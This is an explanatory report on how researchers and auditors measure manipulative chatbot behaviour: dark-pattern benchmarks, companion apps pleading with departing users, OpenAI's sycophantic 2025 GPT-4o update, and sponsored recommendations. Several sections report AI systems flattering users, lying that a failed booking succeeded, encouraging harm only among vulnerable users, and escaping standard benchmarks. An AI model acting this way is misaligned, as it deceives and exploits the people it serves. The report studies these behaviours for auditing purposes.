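The average over all six was 48%. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so this figure does not measure how common they are in ordinary use. The average also mixes behaviour that could earn a developer money with behaviour that probably could not. A company might profit if users treat its chatbot as a friend, but it is hard to see how it would profit from garbled summaries.

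Even for user retention, the line between a dark pattern and ordinary kindness is unclear. In one DarkBench prompt, the user has had a terrible day, has no one to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". A warm reply might keep a lonely person online for hours, or it might help and end there. DarkBench has no real users, so it cannot measure which would happen. The judges also disagreed about where the line was. GPT-4o, whose labels are used for the main results, found user retention in 77% of the answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in 49% of the same answers.

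### Are some models designed to favour their makers?

Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". The table below shows their results averaged across each company's models and compares the three judges on brand bias.

| Company (number of models) | All six categories | Brand bias, judged by GPT-4o | Brand bias, judged by Gemini | Brand bias, judged by Claude |
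|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (4) | 33% | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| Google (3) | 52% | 32% | 14% | 11% |
| OpenAI (4) | 53% | 52% | 44% | 31% |
| Mistral (2) | 58% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Meta (1) | 61% | 26% | 7% | 7% |

OpenAI's models had the highest brand bias according to all three judges' labels. The result for Meta is less reliable. Kran and colleagues use its model, Llama 3, as their example of brand bias, but two of the three judges labelled only 7% of its answers as biased.

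A high score can have innocent explanations too. One of the prompts asks for the best chatbot available today. In the paper's illustration, a good answer ranks OpenAI's GPT-4 first, followed by Claude and other models. If an OpenAI model gives that answer, it recommends its maker's product, but the answer may also be accurate. The model may have learned the ranking from the internet, where people wrote a great deal about GPT-4. This could also explain why Mistral's models scored so low, since a smaller company's model is less likely to belong at the top of such a ranking.

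A fairer test would ask how other companies' models answer the same question:

self-preference = (how often a company's own models favour its product) − (how often other companies' models favour that product)

Suppose OpenAI's models put GPT-4 first in 60% of their answers and other developers' models do so in 55%. The self-preference is then only 5 percentage points, because the other models mostly share the preference for GPT-4. If the other models put GPT-4 first in only 10% of their answers, the self-preference is 50 points and needs another explanation.

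Even 50 points would not prove that a developer designed the behaviour. Developers routinely teach a model its name and maker, and the model could pick up a preference for its maker as a side effect. Kran and colleagues note that models from the same company behave alike, and suggest that this may reflect the company's values and policies. They also suggest that the similarity probably comes from shared training data and methods, which could produce the preference unintentionally. Training examples that praise the company's products, or a reward for recommending them, would be evidence of design. The benchmark did not test for either, and it did not test the private system prompts in the companies' chatbot products.

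### Measurements of newer models

DarkBench's models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them several times. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 mostly newer models, including four released in September 2026. They first wrote a code of conduct with advice from psychologists and people who work on user safety. They disclose that some of the advice came from lawyers involved in lawsuits over chatbot harms. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect its users' relationships with other people, and avoid prolonging conversations beyond what users came for.

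To find realistic questions, the researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A small, cheap model looked through 1.4 million English opening messages for casual conversations in which ChatGPT's reply had broken the code, and two stronger models checked its findings. Removing duplicates and mistakes left 322 messages, to which the researchers added 647 that language models had rewritten from near misses. An LLM judge then checked each model's answers against the rules that each message was likely to make a model break, for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

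When the researchers first published results, in May 2026, the best of 22 models broke the rules in 27.2% of checks. By September the best was xAI's Grok 4.7, with 13.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 19.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at 28.6%, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba remained around 60%. The researchers kept a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so the test consists of messages known to cause trouble, and these percentages don't estimate prevalence either.

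The September models came out after the questions were public, so a company could have trained its model to pass them. Huang and colleagues guarded against this with 229 longer conversations that they have not released. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again broke the rules least often, in 20.1% and 24.0% of checks, so the improvement extends beyond the published questions.

xAI's earlier model Grok 3 had the worst score of all, 67.3%, and the company went from last to first in 19 months. That makes it harder for any developer to argue that this behaviour is an unavoidable side effect of the technology. But it doesn't follow that xAI had wanted the behaviour before, or that it set out to remove it.

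The overall score can mislead someone investigating engagement. Only one of the nine rules concerns what the paper calls engagement hooks, meaning tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. The most common failures were not disclosing that the chatbot was an AI when users seemed to treat it as a person (63% on average), offering itself in place of human company (63%) and flattery (54%). A company's overall score could improve while one of these got worse. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, although Anthropic's overall score hardly changed.

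### Patterns in the product and what users notice

Tests of a model also miss whatever a company builds around it. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) looked at whole products in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. They picked out the dark patterns in existing lists that could apply to chatbots, then looked for examples. Their taxonomy has 37 patterns in five groups: excessive data collection, misleading information, tactics to increase engagement, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. The taxonomy does not measure how common these patterns are.

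Several of the examples are interface features. Replika, a companion app whose chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner, rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. ChatGPT sometimes suggests that a user take a break, but the pop-up puts "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to stop in plain text that reads "This was helpful". An interface feature is easier to trace to a decision than a clingy message from the chatbot, because somebody had to design the feature and may have compared it with alternatives. But the design alone doesn't show what the company expected the feature to do.

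A taxonomy can also make helpful behaviour look suspicious. When a user asked for advice on furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues cite this as an example of pressing users for more information than they meant to share, while acknowledging that such questions can be useful. Anyone who just counted follow-up questions would find this pattern almost everywhere.

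Asking users is an unreliable way to measure dark patterns. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play, false claims of authority and signs of a commercial agenda, but they often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A few people liked a pattern they had recognised because it was comforting or convenient. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but the result is consistent with Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that mild dark patterns often go unnoticed. An auditor who relies on complaints will probably hear mainly about the most obvious manipulation.

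*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a way to measure a dark pattern and its effect together. Participants plan a trip or research a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers have set up to use five dark patterns at fixed points in each task. After each one, the participant chooses between two named brands, or accepts or declines the chatbot's suggestion. The researchers also check that the planned pattern appeared, because the chatbot generates new replies each time. The method works well for manipulation that aims at a particular choice. Attention-holding behaviour is harder to study this way, because its result is a longer conversation, which may also happen because the user is enjoying it.

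### When a user says goodbye

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a definition of attention-capturing dark patterns as designs that maximise use "against the person's will". When users say goodbye, they show that they want to stop, which can't be inferred from time spent alone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) therefore studied how companion apps respond when users say they are leaving.

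The researchers tested six apps. They held a conversation of four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two people then classified the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
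| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

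The researchers then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to test whether these replies work. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built. When participants said goodbye, Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

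All five messages kept people longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." On average, people who received it sent another 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a polite farewell. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, which is fair for messages but sounds more dramatic than the added time, which was less than a minute and a half.

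Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" message and out of anger after the pushier ones, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the farewell. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

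In the last experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell exchange and gave their opinion of the app. Messages that were needy or threatened to restrain the user made people more inclined to stop using the app, criticise it to others and consider the company liable. The "one more thing" message had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to avoid needy or restraining messages, but much less reason to avoid the "one more thing" message, which works best.

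"One more thing" invites a reply in any conversation, so part of its effect in these experiments comes from ordinary manners. The study measured how long people stayed and what they thought, but not whether they were harmed. The participants were also paid and new to Jessie. Lonely people who use such an app every night might be affected much more by the phrase, or might have learned to ignore it.

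The audit of real apps is weaker evidence about what developers intended. De Freitas and colleagues say the zero rate at Flourish supports their assumption that an app behaves differently if its designers want wellbeing instead of retention. But Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in more than its aims. The researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. If some of these were written as jealous lovers, a reply like "No, you're not going" might be in character. The researchers say it is unknown whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is.

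### A farewell test for auditors

An auditor could turn this study into a regular test that needs only black-box access. The test would keep the study's basic script: open a new account, send a few ordinary messages, say a clear goodbye, and record the reply. The auditor would define a manipulative reply beforehand and hide the app's name from the people who classify the replies. An LLM judge could do some of the classifying once the auditor had compared its labels with the human ones. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) follows a similar procedure for the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It compares an AI agent's findings with human labels on 100 sites before running the agent on all 456.

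The number of accounts depends on the differences the auditor wants to detect. If a proportion p of n replies is manipulative, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 conversations per app, Replika's 31% and Character.ai's 26.5% each have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between them could easily be due to chance, but the gap between PolyBuzz and Chai is unlikely to be. The auditor would need about 1,600 conversations with each app to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between Replika and Character.ai.

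Next, the auditor would compare products with different business models, such as apps funded by advertising, by subscriptions and by charities. To rule out the jealous-lover explanation, the auditor could write one plain character and create it on every platform that allows this. If the auditor knows which model an app uses, they could also say goodbye to that model outside the app. If the model says goodbye politely there but begs the user to stay in the app, the company's instructions or further training are the likely cause.

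Comparisons within a single app would be even more informative, because they hold the company constant. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion platforms are developing ways to charge for interaction, including limits on how much a user can talk. Suppose an app gives free users 50 messages a day and sells unlimited use for a flat monthly fee. A free user who keeps talking may reach the limit and pay, while a subscriber who does so adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in extra revenue that day. If the app begged free users to stay but let subscribers go, the difference would be hard to attribute to training data. Equal treatment would not rule out deliberate design, since the company may also want subscribers to form a habit and renew.

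The auditor can also create some of the evidence of what the company knew, which is otherwise available only inside the company. If the auditor sends the results to a named executive, with examples and a date, and repeats the test six months later, the company can no longer say it did not know. De Freitas and colleagues published their findings in August 2025 and named the apps, so repeating the goodbye messages on the same five apps would already show which ones still respond with pleas to stay.

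## Was ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025 intended, and what would have shown it?

OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic ChatGPT update that it released and withdrew in April 2025, and the *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. These accounts agree on most of what happened, but not on how clearly OpenAI's testers warned about the problem before the launch.

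### How the update reached users

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. In the model's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones into a single model, and evaluated the result.

OpenAI says the April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, recent data and user feedback. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a term to a weighted sum of rewards can weaken the existing terms even if their weights stay the same, because they then make up a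 smaller share of the total.

The new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that it felt slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the model because it gave the good test results more weight than a few people's impressions.

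OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, "in ways that were not intended".

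### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025), a *Times* investigation, describes what happened inside OpenAI during the same weeks. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was known internally as HH, and OpenAI later restored GG, the version from late March.

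| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Testers' verdict | Some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | HH was too keen to prolong conversations and flatter users, and the team opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
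| Cause | The thumbs signal and other changes weakened the primary reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Restored version | More balanced | Also sycophantic |

The two accounts of the testers' verdict may both be true. OpenAI says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the Slack channel could have contained informal discussion that was never included in the official test results. The employees were also recalling events from months earlier, and some spoke anonymously. The channel's messages would show who raised the problem, when, and whether anyone who approved the launch had read them.

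The *Times* also reported that by April 2025 the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that tracking usage had been controversial when OpenAI started in early 2023. In October 2025, Turley sent staff a message saying that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

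OpenAI does not deny that it tracks how often users return. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Many surely do, but a return visit for praise counts the same as one for help with a spreadsheet, so return rates alone cannot support OpenAI's interpretation. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* adds a reason for doubt. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning on internal evaluations, so users probably didn't like those versions for being much better at hard questions.

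### How choosing between versions can optimise for return visits

OpenAI has not said that it rewarded the model for return visits during training. It may not have needed to, because releasing the candidate model that brings back the most users also selects for engagement, even if nobody measured the traits that bring them back.

A simple calculation shows how this can add up. Suppose a company makes n candidates for each update, and that their agreeableness and their return rates vary at random around the current version's. If it always releases the candidate with the highest return rate, the expected rise in agreeableness is

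rise per update = r × mₙ

Here r is the correlation between agreeableness and return rate, and mₙ is how far the best of n random candidates lies above the average, in standard deviations. With five candidates, mₙ is about 1.16. If r is 0.5, each update makes the model about 0.58 standard deviations more agreeable. Five such updates, each starting from the last winner, add up to about 2.9 standard deviations, a level that about one in 500 of the original candidates would have reached.

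The numbers are invented, and real A/B tests are noisy, which would slow the drift. Selection is also weaker than training, since it can only pick from versions that training has already produced. But it can hinder fixes. If a less flattering version loses some daily users, a company that requires good usage figures will reject it and record the drop in usage as the reason.

OpenAI trained HH partly on user approval and then chose it partly for its popularity, so HH was subject to both kinds of pressure. An auditor who examined only the reward signals might find no mention of return visits and wrongly conclude that the company had not optimised for them. To measure the effect of selection, the auditor would have to test the rejected candidates too. If they flattered users less than HH did, the choice of version contributed to the sycophancy, whereas similar levels of flattery would mean that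 training was mainly responsible.

### Accident, foresight, toleration or goal?

OpenAI presents the release of HH as an accident. Two facts support this account. The flattery broke the company's published rules, and OpenAI withdrew the model even though its test users had liked it. The speed of the withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks, because users were already mocking ChatGPT in public. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test raises some doubt about its account, since its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022 and OpenAI knew of the risk. However, the *Times* reports that work on such a test was already under way, and nothing published suggests that anyone delayed it to avoid learning the result.

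The case that OpenAI foresaw the harm depends mostly on the testers. If the *Times* is right, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone recognised the flattery before the launch. That doesn't show that the team expected it to hurt people, but OpenAI had some grounds to expect this. In autumn 2024, it studied users' wellbeing with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 people and following 981 others for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a reason for caution about a version that increases use.

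Some staff had worried much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology after Replika began using it for companion chatbots in 2020. Krueger told the *Times* that the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This statement is evidence that an employee foresaw this type of harm, but not that the people who approved HH expected the update to cause it.

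The charge that OpenAI tolerated sycophancy is better supported, and it concerns GG more than HH. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the *Times*, these included GG. OpenAI restored GG anyway, because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. On 2 May the company wrote that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Hundreds of millions of people were then using GG, which Altman had apparently just called sycophantic. In August OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default.

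OpenAI can reply that GG was much milder than HH, that no better version was ready, and that it was working on fixes. Those may be good reasons for keeping GG, but any harm it did would still count as tolerated. The severity of that harm is harder to establish. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of these cases can be traced to GG, and some of the people may already have been ill.

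### Did OpenAI engineer agreeableness?

Eight American states go further and allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say OpenAI then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, summarises their argument.

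Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues in more detail that the design was deliberate. It calls sycophancy a "design feature" and ChatGPT's tendency to prolong conversations "purposeful". It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida argues that OpenAI profits from such conversations through training data and subscriptions.

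This is good evidence that ChatGPT flattered Brooks and plausible evidence of a motive, but it does not show that anyone decided to make the model flatter people. The "yes" count also needs a comparison, because the right answer to many ordinary questions is yes. Florida itself calls the design reckless at best and wilful at worst. Except where it cites OpenAI's public statements, it makes its allegations "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

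The lawsuits may never settle whether OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be sycophantic. The eight states rely on consumer protection law, under which intent to make the chatbot flatter users need not be shown. OpenAI could lose for misleading the public about a danger it knew of, as Meta did in New Mexico. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas makes this kind of claim, alleging that OpenAI knew of serious risks and still sold ChatGPT as safe.

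OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that its protections for young people lead the industry, and that it keeps adding safeguards. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier events. These points are about what OpenAI does now and don't address the charge that it engineered agreeableness. The company also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A low average doesn't rule out a serious problem. If 95 teenagers out of 100 used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

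### When a model manipulates only the users on whom it works

The sycophancy of HH, the ChatGPT update released in April 2025, was easy to notice because the model flattered almost everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months earlier, showed that training on user feedback can also produce a model that behaves badly with only a few people.

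The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the approved answers and away from the rejected ones, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the tool the model used to book tickets failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Those who wanted encouragement rewarded it, so the model learned to encourage them.

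The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Only a small group still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not reveal who was gullible, so the model could use other differences between the groups. It learned to treat the groups differently because that earned the most approval, although nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people.

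Standard tests did not detect the change: the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

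Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiments show that a developer can cause targeted manipulation without planning it, using the kind of feedback that OpenAI later added. They don't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots, or that it happened in GPT-4o, because all the users were simulated and came with descriptions that made them easier to tell apart than real people.

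An audit that reports only an average can miss such behaviour. If a share s of users is vulnerable, the average rate of harmful answers is

average = s × v + (1 − s) × o

where v is the rate for vulnerable users and o is the rate for others. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and the model gives them harmful answers 80% of the time, but never harms anyone else. The average is 1.6%. A model that gave every user a harmful answer 1.6% of the time would have the same average, although it would be far less dangerous to any one person. And if the auditor's test users include nobody vulnerable, the measured rate for the first model is zero.

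Auditors should therefore report v and o separately. They can ask the same question several times and change only what the model is told about the user, such as describing the user as independent in one conversation and as isolated and trusting in another. Auditors may not guess which details affect the model's answers, so the developer's training conversations would be a better source of test cases, but outsiders don't normally have them. Williams and colleagues found that LLM judges could detect overtly harmful answers in such conversations but often missed subtler ones.

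In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the *Times* calculated would be 560,000 people. An auditor would need to know how ChatGPT answered these users, which the estimate does not cover.

### The evidence that would have settled it

A simple sycophancy test could have caught HH before its release. The tester would ask the model to rate many business plans out of ten, presenting each plan once as the user's own cherished idea and once as a stranger's. The average difference between the two ratings would measure how much the model inflates its ratings for the user's own ideas. If the difference had been half a point before the March update, one and a half points after it and three points in HH, the test would have flagged both updates. The test would also need to include users who seem vulnerable and report their results separately.

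An outside auditor could run this test with black-box access, but would have to start before the update, because a company can remove the old version from its product at any time. The test alone would not establish intent, but if OpenAI had run it and launched HH despite a bad result, the harm would have been hard to call an accident. A company that wants to be able to plead ignorance therefore has a reason not to test. OpenAI says it has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

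The weights of the reward signals would show how much influence OpenAI gave users' approval, and whether it had increased that influence before HH. An auditor with white-box access and the training data could retrain the model without the thumbs signal and repeat the sycophancy test. OpenAI may already have much of this evidence, because it tests changes separately before combining them. If the model became sycophantic only after staff combined the changes, that would support the company's account. If the thumbs signal alone caused the sycophancy, and someone had noticed, it would look more like a foreseen harm than an accident.

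The record of the launch decision would be the best evidence of intent. It should contain the A/B results for every candidate, the testers' comments, the names of the people who read them, and the reasons for choosing HH. If testers complained only vaguely about tone, that would fit OpenAI's account. A clear warning about flattery and its effect on vulnerable users, followed by approval because more people came back, would show that the company foresaw the harm. Proving the states' strongest allegation would require a record of someone asking for a more flattering model to win users' trust or keep them talking.

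The auditor should also ask for the record of the decision to restore GG, including any measurements of its sycophancy and the older versions OpenAI considered. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. Investigators may therefore eventually learn what OpenAI knew about both versions.

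## How can an auditor find covert commercial steering?

Covert steering means secretly pushing users towards a choice that benefits someone else. A single conversation rarely reveals it. If a booking assistant recommends a $900 flight when another costs $600, the more expensive one may simply have a better connection. Zac and Gal also found that even chatbots not told to upsell led people to spend more. The auditor therefore needs to know what the assistant would have recommended if nobody had paid to influence it.

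A matched-pair test supplies that comparison. The auditor sends two requests that are identical except for one commercial fact, such as whether a certain airline pays a commission, and repeats the pair many times because a model's answers vary. The steering effect is the difference between the two recommendation rates:

steering effect = (rate when the seller pays) − (rate when the seller does not pay)

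The average cost to users follows from it:

extra cost per request = steering effect × price gap

Suppose the assistant recommends a $900 flight in 10% of requests when no airline pays, and in 45% when the airline selling that flight pays. The steering effect is 35 percentage points. If the flight costs $300 more than the alternative and customers always take the advice, the sponsorship costs them an average of 0.35 × $300 = $105 per request. If only half of them take it, the cost is $52.50 per request, or $5.25 million over 100,000 requests. Without the 10% baseline, the auditor would blame the sponsor for recommendations the assistant would have made anyway.

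The cost formula assumes that the two products differ only in price. If the more expensive flight is also three hours shorter, some customers will welcome the recommendation, so the auditor should choose products that are otherwise alike.

### What has to stay the same

Any other difference between the two requests, such as the user's profile, can look like steering. Wu and colleagues described some customers as surgeons or senior lawyers and others as warehouse or fast-food workers. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to the first group 64.1% of the time and to the second 48.6%. An auditor who sent the sponsored request as a surgeon and the unsponsored one as a warehouse worker could measure about 15 percentage points of "steering" that came only from the customer's job. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can have the same effect, so the auditor should switch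 it off or use new accounts.

A model may also favour whichever option it reads first, so the sponsored product should come first in half of the pairs. Because prices and advertisements vary by country and by day, both requests should come from the same place at about the same time.

Results also depend on the model version, which a company can change without changing the product's name. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with the roughly 71% that the researchers calculated from the original results. They think the most likely explanation is that the name "GPT-4o" referred to a different version of the model by then.

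The same researchers found that small scoring mistakes could hide an effect almost completely. In their first attempt, one LLM judge used up its output limit on reasoning and never gave a verdict. The measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%. In another case, the judge was given the model's hidden reasoning as well as its answer, and it marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer because the word "sponsoring" appeared in the reasoning.

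Even when an auditor controls for all of this, two identical requests may get different answers. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, therefore used pairs of accounts with the same name, age and behaviour. Differences within a pair show how much the system varies by itself, and only a difference larger than that counts as evidence.

### How strongly sponsorship moves recommendations

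In the flight experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues drew that flight's price from between $1,200 and $1,500 and the other flight's from between $500 and $699, so the sponsored flight usually cost more than twice as much, and the average gap was about $750. If Grok would never have recommended the more expensive flight without a sponsor, a rough estimate of the sponsorship's cost to customers is 0.83 × $750, or about $620, per request.

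The 83% recommendation rate is an upper limit on the steering effect, because it includes any recommendations the model would have made without steering. That baseline rate is probably low, since the flights were otherwise similar. In *Just Ask for a Table*, ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The 1.0% is an imperfect baseline, because a table draws attention to the price.

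When customers asked to book an unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 interrupted with a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials on average across all conditions. The rate was highest, at 94%, for low-income customers when the model reasoned before answering. The sponsored flight was much more expensive, though some interruptions would be welcome if the alternative were better.

The models' descriptions of the two flights are more informative, because here the experiment provides a baseline. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so a model that ignored sponsorship would make the sponsored flight sound better at most half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 96% of the answers that mentioned that flight. GPT-5.1 often interrupted to mention the sponsored flight, but it made the flight sound better in only 18% to 51% of such answers, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned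 first.

The researchers also set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. Most models responded much less consistently to these changes than to the customer's wealth, perhaps because many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase. An auditor who changed only the size of the payment might wrongly conclude that payment made no difference.

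The clearest matched-pair test so far is "Ad-verse Effects", published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models saw each case either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options. Across 258,559 responses, the share choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% without the advertisement to 47.6% with it, a steering effect of 12.6 percentage points.

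The average may hide very uneven effects. In four of the 33 cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models did this, those four cases would account for about 12 points of the 12.6-point average, and the advertisements would have changed little in the other 29. Auditors should therefore report the effect for each case as well as the average.

A check of medical accuracy would probably have missed the steering, because the models often switched between treatments that were all appropriate. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement. The researchers did not study what the changed recommendations would cost patients or whether they would harm anyone's health.

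The AI companies may not have intended their models to respond to drug advertisements. But a company that read these results and then placed such advertisements where its model could see them would at least be tolerating the effect.

### Would users notice?

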